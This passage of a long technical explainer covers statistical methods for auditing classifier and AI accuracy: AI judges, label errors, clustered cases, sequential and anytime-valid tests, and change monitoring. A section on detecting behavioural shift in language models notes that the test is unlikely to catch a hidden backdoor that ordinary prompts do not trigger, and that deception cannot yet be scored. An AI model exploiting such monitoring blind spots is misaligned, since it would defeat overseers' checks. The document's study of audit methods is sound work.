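human labels, where R² is the share of the variation in human labels that the AI's ratings predict. With n* = 200, R² = 0.70 and 2,000 AI ratings, n is 65. More AI ratings help less and less, because n can never fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach when errors are rare. If a classifier is wrong in 5% of cases and the AI judge correctly identifies both right and wrong decisions 95% of the time, the judge marks most of the errors as wrong, but about half of its "wrong" marks fall on correct decisions. R² is then about 0.45. For the audit of 233 cases, 2,330 AI ratings would cut the number of human labels needed to about 135. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, R² is about 0.10 and the auditor would still need about 213 human labels.

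A very small human sample is risky for the same reason. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises at least 30 human labels for each condition. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing no errors, in which case the auditor could not use it to measure how the judge treats wrong decisions.

Ham and colleagues' procedure, SCALE, reduces costs by choosing for each case whether to get a label from the AI, from a person, or from the AI first and then a person if the AI's label leaves enough doubt. It keeps a running likelihood ratio and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which ordinary tests don't permit. Its design keeps both error probabilities within their limits. In their main simulation, the test distinguishes a rate of 10% from one of 20%, with both error limits at 1%. Obtaining a case costs 1, an AI label that is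 right 80% of the time costs 1, and a human label costs 10. SCALE's expected cost is 1,093, compared with 1,718 for human labels alone and 2,021 for AI labels alone, a saving of 36% on the cheaper alternative. With error limits of 0.01%, the saving rises to 39%.

The saving depends on the price of a human label. At a price of 2, SCALE has no advantage over human labels alone, and at 50 it has none over AI labels alone.

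These figures also assume that the auditor knows how often the AI judge errs. When the auditor doesn't know this, Ham and colleagues have people label a pilot sample until it contains a set number of both correct and wrong decisions. For a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time, collecting 100 wrong decisions takes about 2,000 human labels on average, more than eight times as many as the whole audit of 233. A pilot of that size is worthwhile only if the auditor can reuse it in many later audits with the same judge and similar cases. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also estimates the judge's errors from a small human-labelled set, and adjusts the certification threshold for the uncertainty in that estimate.

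## What if labels are wrong, cases are dependent or the reference accuracy is an estimate?

The critical value of ten errors comes from a binomial distribution with an error rate of 0.05. That distribution describes the audit only if all 100 labels are correct, the cases are independent, and 0.95 is the classifier's true original accuracy rather than an estimate. If these conditions don't hold, the real false-alarm rate may be several times higher than the 0.028 an auditor would report.

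### Wrong labels

Suppose the expert who labels the cases gets a share r of them wrong, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. In a task with two classes, the label and the classifier agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the observed agreement is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.02, this is 0.931 + 0.001 = 0.932. The auditor counts an average of 6.8 errors per 100 cases instead of 5, and a reliable classifier reaches ten errors with probability 0.142, about five times the rate calculated without label errors. The power also rises, from 0.55 to 0.74, because label errors make an unreliable classifier look worse too.

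An auditor who knows r can calculate the threshold from 0.932 instead of 0.95. The critical value is then twelve errors, and the test has a size of 0.039 and a power of 0.50. This correction can't recover all the lost power, because label errors shrink the gap between the two accuracies from 0.05 to 0.05 × (1 − 2r) = 0.048 and make the count of apparent errors vary more.

If r is unknown, the auditor can ask a second expert to recheck the disagreements, about seven cases in an audit of a reliable classifier. The second expert should not know which answer came from the classifier. If this expert is always right, the count omits only the classifier errors that matched a wrong label, about one case in 1,000, and the false-alarm rate is slightly below 0.028.

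This remedy fails if the expert and the classifier make the same mistakes, which is likely when the classifier learned from that expert's labels. At worst, every wrong label falls on a case that the classifier also gets wrong. A degraded classifier then appears to have an error rate of 8%, and the test's power drops from 0.55 to 0.28. These shared mistakes look like agreements, so the auditor would have to recheck some agreements too.

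Some tasks have no correct label. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of deciding whether a social media post is offensive. A system can look highly accurate on such a task while only reproducing the average labeller's opinion. An audit can instead test agreement with a named group of labellers, and the certificate should state that this is what was tested.

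### When an AI judge supplies the labels

An AI judge may be better at recognising correct decisions than wrong ones, so a single r cannot describe its mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* uses two rates. Let t be the share of wrong decisions that the judge marks as wrong, and f the share of correct decisions that it marks as wrong. If the highest tolerable error rate is ε, a system exactly at that limit will have a share

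ε′ = f + (t − f)ε

of its decisions marked as wrong. With t = 1 − r and f = r, this is the formula for a human labeller again, written for errors instead of agreement.

As in the certification test, the null hypothesis is that the error rate is too high, here at least ε. People label a small random sample, which gives estimates of t and f, and the judge labels a much larger sample of N cases. At a significance level of 0.05, the auditor certifies the system if the share that the judge marks as wrong is below

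ε′ − 1.645 × √[ε′(1 − ε′)/N + ε² t(1 − t)/n1 + (1 − ε)² f(1 − f)/n0]

where n1 and n0 are the numbers of wrong and correct decisions in the human sample. The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two allow for the uncertainty in t and f.

Those two terms can account for most of the uncertainty. The paper's simulation uses 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. With those sample sizes and ε = 0.25, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a system exactly at the limit should have 30% of its decisions marked as wrong, and the formula gives a cut-off of 25.0%. Without the last two terms, the cut-off would be 29.2%, and the probability of certifying such a system would rise from 5% to about 40%. Another 10,000 judge labels would make almost no difference, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

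The experiments used two datasets of toxic and hateful comments and one of unsafe chatbot answers, with Llama models among the judges. The method kept false certifications at the 5% level. With a good judge, it certified sound systems considerably more often than a test on the human labels alone, but with a poor judge it could do worse. It always did worse than an ideal test that used the exact values of t and f.

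The paper also derives the condition under which the judge helps. For a classifier with an error rate of 5% and a limit of 10%, the judge must be right on slightly more than 96% of both wrong and correct decisions. A judge that is right 95% of the time would be worse than no judge. Kim still calculates savings for such a judge because Kim's method measures the classifier's errors from the human labels and uses the judge's ratings only to reduce the noise. Methods of that type, known as prediction-powered inference, also usually had more power in the experiments. The less powerful method gives the auditor an explicit estimate of how the judge errs, which helps in choosing a judge.

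The formula relies on normal approximations, which the paper acknowledges may be inaccurate when failures are rare. In a human sample of 100 with an error rate of 5%, the estimate of t depends on about five cases. If the judge catches all five, the estimated t is 1 and its term under the root is zero, so the formula includes no uncertainty about t. The paper suggests Clopper-Pearson bounds as a future remedy.

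### Cases that go wrong together

Suppose that, to save effort, the auditor picks 20 patients and labels five scans from each. A patient's metal implant may cause errors on all five. In the extreme case where a patient's scans are either all right or all wrong, the 100 labelled scans provide only 20 independent observations. Errors then come in fives, so two misclassified patients are enough for a flag, and a reliable classifier has a false-alarm rate of 0.264.

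Usually the dependence is weaker. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) measures it by the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters (here, patients). If a single case has variance v, the number of errors among m cases from one patient has variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term is the variance for independent cases, and the second adds ρv for every ordered pair. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With five scans per patient and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so the standard deviation is 18% larger than the binomial formula gives, and the 100 scans provide about as much information as 71 independent ones.

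To recompute the size, the auditor needs the whole distribution of the error count, not just its variance. One suitable model is the beta-binomial, in which each patient has a separate error rate drawn from a beta distribution. With a mean error rate of 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the probability of ten or more errors is 0.054, which is nearly double the binomial figure and above the limit. Raising the critical value to eleven lowers this probability to 0.029, but the power falls to 0.42.

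A common shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the binomial formula. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this a first-order heuristic and prefers the beta-binomial. In this audit the shortcut gives a critical value of 8 errors in 71, or 11.3%. For the actual 100 cases, that rate translates to a critical value of 12 errors, one more than necessary.

The auditor can also estimate the extra variance from the results themselves. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does this for language-model tests that ask several questions about one passage of text. For each pair of answers in the same cluster, it multiplies their deviations from the average score. It then divides the sum of these products by n² and adds the result to the usual squared standard error. The paper warns that published confidence intervals for reading-comprehension tests are probably too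 narrow without this correction. The method works well with many clusters, but 20 patients and about five errors would give a very rough estimate.

The simplest solution is to avoid clusters when drawing the sample. An auditor who draws 100 scans at random from a log covering thousands of patients will rarely get two from the same patient. Random drawing makes the sampled results independent even if errors in the log come in bursts, but the verdict then applies only to the period the log covers.

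When responses are clustered by prompt, the rate of harm per prompt can also differ from the rate per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, which gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and one prompt can produce both harmless and harmful ones. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were harmful. Anthropic's report doesn't give enough detail to calculate a rate per response.

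The same arithmetic applies to an AI judge that rates each case several times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates a design effect for these ratings, because a judge that misclassifies a case once will often do so again. With ρ = 0.5, five ratings give less information than two independent ones. The paper calculates the effect separately for correct and incorrect answers. Pooling them would make an accurate judge's ratings look highly correlated just because it accepts most correct answers and rejects most incorrect ones.

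### A reference that is itself an estimate

A certified accuracy of 0.95 often means that the classifier got 475 out of 500 test cases right. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.93 gets at least 475 right about one time in twenty. If its accuracy then stays at 0.93, the audit of 100 cases has a 16% chance of flagging it for a decline that never happened. The risk is greater if the vendor tested several candidate models and certified the one with the best score, since that score probably overstates the model's accuracy.

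Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on the terms of the certificate. Dolin and colleagues distinguish testing whether performance meets a fixed specification from testing whether it has fallen since before deployment. If the vendor promised an accuracy of 0.95, that is a requirement, and a classifier that never reached it should be flagged. If the vendor promised only that accuracy would not decline, the auditor has to compare two samples, both with sampling error.

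Fisher's exact test makes this comparison without assuming a value for p0. Suppose there were 25 errors in the 500 test cases and ten in the audit. If nothing has changed, the 35 errors are equally likely to fall on any of the 600 cases. The probability that ten or more of them fall among the 100 audited cases is 0.0496, which is just enough for a flag at α = 0.05. With a smaller test set, the auditor needs more errors:

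| Size of the test set (5% errors found) | Audit of 100 flags at | Chance of catching a fall to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 errors | 0.20 |
| 200 | 11 errors | 0.42 |
| 500 | 10 errors | 0.55 |
| Accuracy known exactly | 10 errors | 0.55 |

Labels for the original test set therefore help every later audit. The auditor can put the burden of proof on the vendor by using a non-inferiority test, whose null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed margin.

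The parties also have to agree on which accuracy is the reference. In *Information and reference requirements for auditing collider classifiers*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) discuss classifiers that separate interesting particle collisions from background events. Before seeing any labels, the analyst records the model, the population, the performance measure, the reference, the tolerated drop and the maximum number of labels. Changing the reference afterwards changes the claim, so the error guarantee no longer applies.

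For example, a prototype may have scored 0.95 while the version a hospital received scored 0.93. If that version still scores 0.93 and the tolerated drop is 0.01, it fails when the prototype's score is the reference, even though it would pass if compared with its own original score.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues show how much such choices can matter by replaying 19,680 pairs of simulated audits. One audit in each pair counted every collision equally, and the other weighted collisions by their physical importance and used a matching reference. Both used the same random draws. The change turned 536 "supported" verdicts into "unresolved" ones and 226 "unresolved" verdicts into "supported" ones. These differences are not mistakes, because the two audits test different claims. The pairs also share models and data, so they amount to far fewer than 19,680 independent trials. The paper's guarantee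 treats the reference as a fixed number, so it doesn't cover sampling error in the reference, which Fisher's test allows for.

### Auditing without labels

If labels arrive late or never, an auditor can look for signs of a drop in accuracy in the classifier's outputs. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to estimate the probability that each prediction is correct, using signals such as the classifier's confidence. It averages these probabilities over the labelled test data and over the new, unlabelled data, then applies a non-inferiority test to the difference. The verdict is either "suitable" or "inconclusive", and α caps the probability of calling a classifier suitable when its accuracy has dropped by more than the margin.

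The condition for that guarantee is hard to meet. Suppose the second model overstates accuracy by one point on the test data and by four points on the new data. The estimated decline is then three points smaller than the real one, so the auditor has to reduce the margin by three points. But the auditor needs labels from the new data to discover the four-point error. Pouget and colleagues show that no limit on false verdicts is possible without information about these errors, and they suggest collecting a small labelled sample from time to time.

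Their experiments did not correct the margin, and the method still did well. They used satellite images, cell images and online comments, with a margin of zero and α = 0.05. The average rate of wrong "suitable" verdicts was between 0 and 0.031, although the estimates come from only three trained models per dataset and one has an uncertainty of ±0.088. On the satellite images, the classifier's accuracy had dropped by more than three points in about 8,400 experiments, and the filter did not approve it in any of them.

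Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement instead of confidence in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Their method, D3M, draws many slightly different versions of the classifier, all consistent with its training, and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the original. Repeating this on samples of familiar data gives a reference distribution, and the monitor flags new data if the disagreement reaches the 1 − α quantile of that distribution. If the new data come from the same distribution as the familiar data, the false-alarm rate is about α. Under further assumptions about how the data change, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the monitor detects harmful changes and does not flag harmless ones.

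With α = 0.10, it detected known declines at these average rates:

| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Photographs from a new collection (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 at 50 cases, which Nguyen and colleagues call a shortcoming of the method. In a separate test on hospital records, the method raised few false alarms over several years in which performance barely changed, and it detected the decline when a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to other age groups.

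Neither method can detect a change that leaves the inputs unchanged. In a recession, a lender may receive the same kinds of applications as before, but more of the borrowers default. The classifier's inputs, outputs and confidence stay the same while its accuracy falls. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues state the general result that if two situations produce the same distribution of observable data, any test flags both with the same probability. Against such a change, a label-free monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 has a power of 0.05, however many cases it checks. An alarm is a good reason to pay for a labelled audit, but the absence of one is not evidence that the classifier is reliable.

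### When predictions change the outcomes

Waiting for the outcome is an easy way to get labels, but the classifier may have changed the outcome. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, give the example of TREWS, a hospital system that predicts septic shock. Doctors are more likely to give antibiotics to patients it rates as high-risk, and some of those patients recover because of the warning. An auditor who looks only at the outcome will count those warnings as errors.

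Suppose a classifier correctly warns that 60 of every 1,000 patients will develop septic shock unless treated, and treatment prevents it in 30 of them. Those 30 warnings are then counted as false alarms, so the classifier's apparent error rate rises from 5% to 8%, and the audit of 100 cases flags it 28% of the time. The apparent error rate rises further if doctors prevent more of the predicted cases.

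Auditing only untreated patients instead would avoid outcomes altered by treatment, but it could miss a decline in the classifier's accuracy, because most untreated patients have low predicted risk. Suppose the classifier's error rate is 2.5% for low-risk patients and 15% for high-risk ones, who make up a fifth of all patients. Suppose also that doctors treat so many high-risk patients that they make up only 5% of the untreated group. If both error rates then double, the overall error rate is 10%, but the rate among untreated patients is only 6.25%. Auditing only the untreated group therefore reduces the test's power from 0.55 to about 0.10.

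False alarms can also increase. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, the only change was in how strongly doctors' decisions followed the predicted risk. This altered the mix of untreated patients, and a monitor of the overall error rate among those patients raised far too many false alarms.

Their remedy is to compare outcomes among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. If doctors decide whom to treat from the prediction alone, untreated patients with a predicted risk of 60% are as ill as treated patients with that prediction, so the untreated patients' outcomes show whether 60% is still right. Doctors may also use other information if the auditor has recorded it and can compare patients who are alike in that respect too. Unrecorded information is also acceptable if the difference it creates between the untreated patients and all patients with the same prediction stays constant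 over time. Feng and colleagues prove that either condition is enough for standard monitoring methods to work on the untreated patients.

An auditor can't fully verify these conditions, because nobody knows what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Power fell by 30% in the worst violation that Feng and colleagues simulated, in which the doctors' behaviour changed at the same time as the classifier's performance. Even when the conditions hold, high trust in the classifier can slow detection, because few high-risk patients remain untreated.

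### When accuracy is the wrong thing to count

Even with perfect labels and independent cases, overall accuracy can change when the classifier hasn't, or stay the same when the classifier has become useless. For example, suppose a classifier tests for a disease that 5% of patients have, and misclassifies 4% of healthy patients and 24% of ill ones. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.05.

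| Situation | Share of patients who are ill | Errors on healthy patients | Errors on ill patients | Accuracy | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As certified | 5% | 4% | 24% | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| The disease spreads | 30% | 4% | 24% | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| It misses twice as many ill patients | 5% | 4% | 48% | 0.938 | 0.09 |
| It calls everyone healthy | 5% | 0% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.03 |

In the second row, the classifier performs as before on each kind of patient, but a larger share of patients are of the kind it misclassifies more often. The flag is correct if the certificate covers accuracy on current patients, because they do receive more wrong results, but it misleads an operator who takes it to mean that the classifier has changed.

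The last row repeats the melanoma problem. A program that never detects the disease has exactly the certified accuracy, so a larger sample would not help the audit.

The auditor can instead test each class separately. With 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, the auditor could flag the classifier if it makes at least 33 errors on the ill patients or at least nine on the healthy ones. The two tests have false-alarm probabilities of 0.026 and 0.019, which total less than 0.05. Together, the tests detect the doubled miss rate more than 99% of the time and always detect the program that calls everyone healthy. The prevalence of the disease does not affect the tests.

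Random sampling would again require many labels, about 2,000 to find 100 ill patients. An ordinary sample of 100 contains about five ill patients. A test on five could flag the classifier only if it missed at least four of them, so the test would detect the doubled miss rate just 16% of the time.

The auditor knows the classifier's verdicts before paying for labels, so it would be cheaper to check 100 patients the classifier called ill and 100 it called healthy. But the error rates in these groups depend on how common the disease is. When 5% of patients are ill, only half of those this classifier calls ill have the disease. When 30% are ill, 89% do, and a vendor could present that rise as an improvement even though the classifier is the same.

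Separate tests can still miss a decline within a class, for example if the classifier gets worse for older patients and better for younger ones. Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether the joint distribution of patients' characteristics and the classifier's correctness has changed, which could reveal such a shift even if average accuracy stays the same. But the more characteristics the test includes, the more labelled cases it needs.

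## How can the audit be repeated without raising too many false alarms?

A certified classifier may stay in use for years, so one audit is rarely enough. Suppose the auditor draws a fresh sample of 100 cases every month and the classifier stays reliable all year. If each audit has a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve audits is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. At the attainable size of 0.028, the chance is still 29%. The contract must therefore specify whether the limit of 0.05 applies to each audit or to the whole year.

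### Dividing the allowance

The simplest way to keep the yearly false-alarm rate within 0.05 is to give each of the twelve audits a twelfth of it, about 0.0042. The probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so this works even if the audits are not independent.

However, the stricter level raises the critical value from 10 errors to 13, because a reliable classifier makes 12 or more with probability 0.0043, which is just too high. The power of each audit against an accuracy of 0.90 falls from 0.55 to 0.20, so a classifier that has degraded that far would go unflagged for five months on average, compared with less than two months under the original rule. To reach a power of 0.90 at the stricter level, the auditor would need about 368 cases a month instead of 221.

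According to *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* (2022), corrections of this kind lose power quickly as the number of tests grows, and the tester has to know that number in advance. An auditor who doesn't know it could use half the false-alarm allowance on the first audit, a quarter on the next and so on. By the tenth audit, the critical value would be 16 errors and the power would be 0.04.

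A better approach is to check again before flagging the classifier. If a month's sample contains at least nine errors, the auditor draws another 100 cases from the same month and flags the classifier only if the new sample also contains at least nine. A reliable classifier fails both checks with probability 0.063² = 0.004, which keeps the yearly false-alarm rate at 0.047. The power is 0.46, more than twice what dividing α gives with a single sample. In months when the classifier is reliable, the second check adds about six labels on average. The gain comes from collecting more labels only when the first sample contains too many errors, an idea that sequential tests take further.

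### Checking one growing sample

Adding cases to the same sample and testing again after each batch differs from drawing a fresh sample every month. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) points out that a fixed-sample test allows only one look at the data. If the auditor stops as soon as the result is significant, the sample size depends on the results, and the binomial calculation no longer gives the false-alarm rate.

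For example, an auditor might test after 50 cases, flagging the classifier if it has made six or more errors, and again after 100, flagging it at ten or more. These tests have false-alarm rates of 0.038 and 0.028. The probability that a reliable classifier fails at least one of them is 0.053, already over the limit. This probability is lower than the sum of the two rates because both tests use the same first 50 cases.

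The false alarm rate keeps rising with more looks. An auditor who tested after every case, with no limit on the number of cases, would eventually flag every reliable classifier. The error count fluctuates around its average, and in an unlimited sample it will at some point exceed that average by 1.645 standard deviations, or by any other fixed number of them. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* calls this practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

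### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows a look after every case. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) updates Λ with each label and has two boundaries. The auditor flags the classifier if Λ reaches the upper one, passes it if Λ falls to the lower one, and otherwise labels another case. For a false-alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, Wald's boundaries are

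(1 − β) / α and β / (1 − α)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the boundaries on Λ are 18 and 0.105, or 2.89 and −2.25 on the log scale. Each error adds 0.693 to ln Λ, and each correct answer subtracts 0.054. A classifier that gets its first 42 cases right therefore passes, while one that makes five errors in its first 15 cases gets a flag.

| Cases labelled so far | Pass at | Continue at | Flag at |
|---|---|---|---|
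| 50 | 0 errors | 1 to 7 errors | 8 or more |
| 100 | 4 or fewer | 5 to 11 errors | 12 or more |
| 150 | 7 or fewer | 8 to 14 errors | 15 or more |
| 200 | 11 or fewer | 12 to 18 errors | 19 or more |

The upper boundary of 18 limits the false-alarm rate. Any sequence of results that ends with Λ at 18 or more is at least 18 times as probable for a degraded classifier as for a reliable one. Summing the probabilities of all such sequences shows that the power is at least 18 times the false-alarm rate. If the power is 0.90, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05.

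The false-alarm rate would be exactly 0.05 if Λ always stopped at exactly 18, but an error doubles Λ and usually carries it past that boundary. Wald's boundaries are therefore approximate, as Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. The boundaries guarantee only that the false-alarm rate is at most α / (1 − β), the miss rate at most β / (1 − α), and the sum of the two at most α + β. In this audit, the limits are 0.056 for false alarms and 0.105 for misses. The actual false-alarm rate is about 0.04, so the overshoot happens to favour the vendor.

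An auditor who needs a firm guarantee for both rates can use boundaries of 1/α = 20 and β = 0.10, which add about five cases to the average audit. Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the waste by cutting off any excess of Λ over 1/α, then increasing Λ slightly at each step by as much as the error limit allows. Their test never stops later than the one with the guaranteed boundaries, and in their simulations it needed fewer cases than Wald's approximate version.

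The average length of an audit is the average value of ln Λ at the end divided by its average change per case. For a reliable classifier, ln Λ falls by 0.0167 per case and ends at about −1.99 on average, which gives 119 cases. For a degraded one, it rises by 0.0207 per case and ends at about 2.38, which gives 115. Overshoot adds a few cases to both. A fixed-sample test with the same error limits needs about 221 cases, so the SPRT saves nearly half the labels. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low as the SPRT's has a smaller average sample under either hypothesis.

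The saving is only an average, and about one audit in seven of a reliable classifier would still be undecided after 221 cases. Audits also take longer if the classifier's accuracy is between the two hypotheses. At an accuracy of 0.928, ln Λ has no tendency to rise or fall, and an audit takes about 174 cases on average. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* reports the same pattern in a simulation that tests whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. A test with a fixed sample size and both error rates at 5% needs 280 tosses. The SPRT needed about 138 for a fair coin and 139 for a 60% coin, but 235 for a 55% coin.

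The SPRT reduces the average number of samples each audit needs, but an auditor who starts a new audit every month, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.05, still has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over the year.

### Evidence that an auditor can check at any time

An e-process limits false alarms over the whole life of an audit. It is an e-value that the auditor updates with each case, and under the null hypothesis its average is at most 1 whatever rule the auditor uses for stopping. Λ is an e-process for the hypothesis that accuracy is exactly 0.95. It starts at 1, and its average multiplier per case is

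0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

Λ is like the wealth of a gambler who bets on errors at fair odds. If the classifier is reliable, no rule for when to stop betting makes a profit on average. If its accuracy is above 0.95, each bet multiplies the wealth by less than 1 on average, so the guarantee still holds.

The limit on false alarms is called Ville's inequality. Suppose the auditor stops when Λ reaches 20, or after some maximum number of cases if it never does. The average of Λ when the auditor stops is 1. Λ is at least 20 if it has reached the boundary and is never negative otherwise, so its average is at least 20 times the probability of reaching the boundary. That probability is therefore at most 0.05, however large the maximum number of cases. In general, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

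An auditor can carry the likelihood ratio Λ over from one month to the next and flag the classifier whenever Λ reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever flagging a reliable one. If the classifier was degraded from the start, flagging it takes about 160 cases on average, compared with about 500 if the auditor instead divides α among twelve audits.

In a single audit of 100 cases, the freedom to stop at any time reduces the power. Λ reaches 20 at some point in 42% of audits of degraded classifiers, while the fixed test flags 55% of them. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives a similar example with 100 normally distributed measurements, where the fixed test has 91% power and the likelihood-ratio test has 79%. If the tester has to learn the size of the effect from the data as they come in, the power drops to 47%.

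They also show how to avoid losing power when the auditor fixes a maximum sample in advance. At each point, the auditor calculates the probability that the fixed test will flag the classifier, given the results so far and assuming that the remaining cases come from a reliable classifier. This probability starts at the size of the test, 0.028. If the first 50 cases contain eight errors, it is 0.72, the probability of at least two more errors in the next 50. After 100 cases, it is 1 if the fixed test flags the classifier and 0 otherwise, so no power is lost.

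The auditor may stop at 0.72 and use that number as the significance level of a new test on fresh cases, and the overall false-alarm rate will still be at most 0.028. Reaching 0.72 does not itself flag the classifier, because the method gives an early flag only once the tenth error has occurred. The method therefore lets the auditor change plans midway without raising this limit, but an auditor who wants quick verdicts should still use a sequential test.

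### When the classifier degrades later

Λ tends to fall while the classifier is reliable. After six months and 600 cases, ln Λ will have fallen to about −10 on average. If accuracy then drops to 0.90, the auditor will need more than 600 further cases for Λ to reach 20, because it starts from such a low value.

The auditor can keep twelve likelihood ratios, one starting each month, and flag the classifier when their average reaches 20. Each ratio stays at 1 until its month begins. An average of e-processes is also an e-process, so the probability of a false alarm during the year is still at most 0.05. If accuracy drops after six months, the average will reach 20 by the time the ratio that started in the seventh month reaches 240, which takes about 280 cases on average.

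Zhou and colleagues use this kind of spreading in audits that look for a weak group, meaning one that makes up at least 5% of cases and on which the system's accuracy is below a target. The auditor uses earlier results to choose each case, and may need several attempts to find such a group. The audit tests two null hypotheses. The first is that no weak group exists, and rejecting it means the system fails. The second is that the auditor's search will eventually settle on a weak group, and rejecting it means the system passes. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so each test can use the full α of 0.05.

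The main experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated systems that were weak in chemistry. It included 100 runs of each setting, with at most 250 labelled cases per audit. Auditors who adapted their search detected the weakness far more often than those who fixed their sampling plan in advance. The most powerful version spread its bets over starting dates and estimated the group's error rate as it went. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was needed only about 15 to 25 cases.

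The inflexible auditors often passed flawed systems because they rarely found the weak group. Such a pass shows only that the auditor's search did not detect a flaw.

Zhou and colleagues also audited a language-model system that extracts facts such as housing problems and substance use from clinical notes. It agreed with human labels in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement varied from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An audit of average accuracy with a target of 83% would pass this system, given enough cases. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, so its results can't be used to estimate overall accuracy.

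### Detecting any change in behaviour

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) test whether a model still behaves like the version an auditor approved. They give both versions the same prompts and score each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on earlier scores, bets on how the two sets of scores differ. If the versions behave alike, the bets break even on average, so the accumulated winnings are an e-process, and the auditor raises an alarm when they reach 1/α. A tolerance setting makes the bets less favourable, so that small differences don't set off an alarm.

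They removed the safety training from three open models, producing ten altered versions of each. With α = 0.05 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered ones. When nothing had changed, the false-alarm rate stayed below 0.05 for all three models, but with only 24 runs per model, that means at most one false alarm each. The assurance that false alarms stay rare therefore comes mainly from the mathematics.

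The test needs a reliable way to score the behaviour being audited, which doesn't yet exist for deception. It is also unlikely to detect a hidden backdoor that ordinary prompts don't trigger. Because the test checks for any difference, an improved model can be flagged too. In nearly every run of one experiment, the test had flagged a model that translated better than the original after 100 samples.

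### Boundaries without a guarantee

Some sequential audits use Wald's boundaries where his argument doesn't apply. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) test whether a classifier's approval rates, or its rates of correct approvals, differ between men and women by more than five percentage points. Both hypotheses are composite, so the test divides the highest probability that any violating pair of rates gives to the data by the highest probability that any compliant pair gives. Choosing the best-fitting rates after seeing the data can push the average of this ratio above 1, and Ville's inequality then no longer limits the chance of a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge this, treat the boundaries as operating thresholds, and report how often the audits were right.

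The results depended on how far the classifier was from the tolerance. In one dataset, approval rates differed by 17 points, and the sequential audit found the violation in all 20 runs after about 200 queries on average, compared with 4,000 for the fixed audit. When the gap in correct approvals was about 8 points, the sequential audit found the violation in only 20% to 30% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest, while the fixed audit was always right. The sequential audit also wrongly rejected one compliant classifier in two of 20 runs. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether its true false alarm rate is above 5%, and without a proof the auditor has no other assurance that it isn't.

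### Monitoring without an end date

A change-detection chart is often more suitable for monitoring that continues indefinitely. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the same steps as ln Λ but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. A long reliable period therefore can't push the total below zero, which would delay an alarm if the classifier later became unreliable. The auditor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

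Every CUSUM eventually raises a false alarm, so the auditor can't fix a single α for the whole audit and instead chooses h to set the average time between false alarms. With h = 4, a reliable classifier sets off an alarm roughly once in 3,500 to 4,000 cases, or about every three years at 100 cases a month. The chance of a false alarm in any given year is roughly one in four. A fall to 0.90 takes about 160 cases to detect, whenever it happens. Raising h to about 5.8 reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 5% but increases the delay to about 250 cases.

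The lower threshold makes sense if an alarm only leads someone to investigate, because a false alarm then wastes a few hours of work. If an alarm leads directly to withdrawal of the certificate, the vendor has good reason to insist on an e-process or a strict yearly limit.

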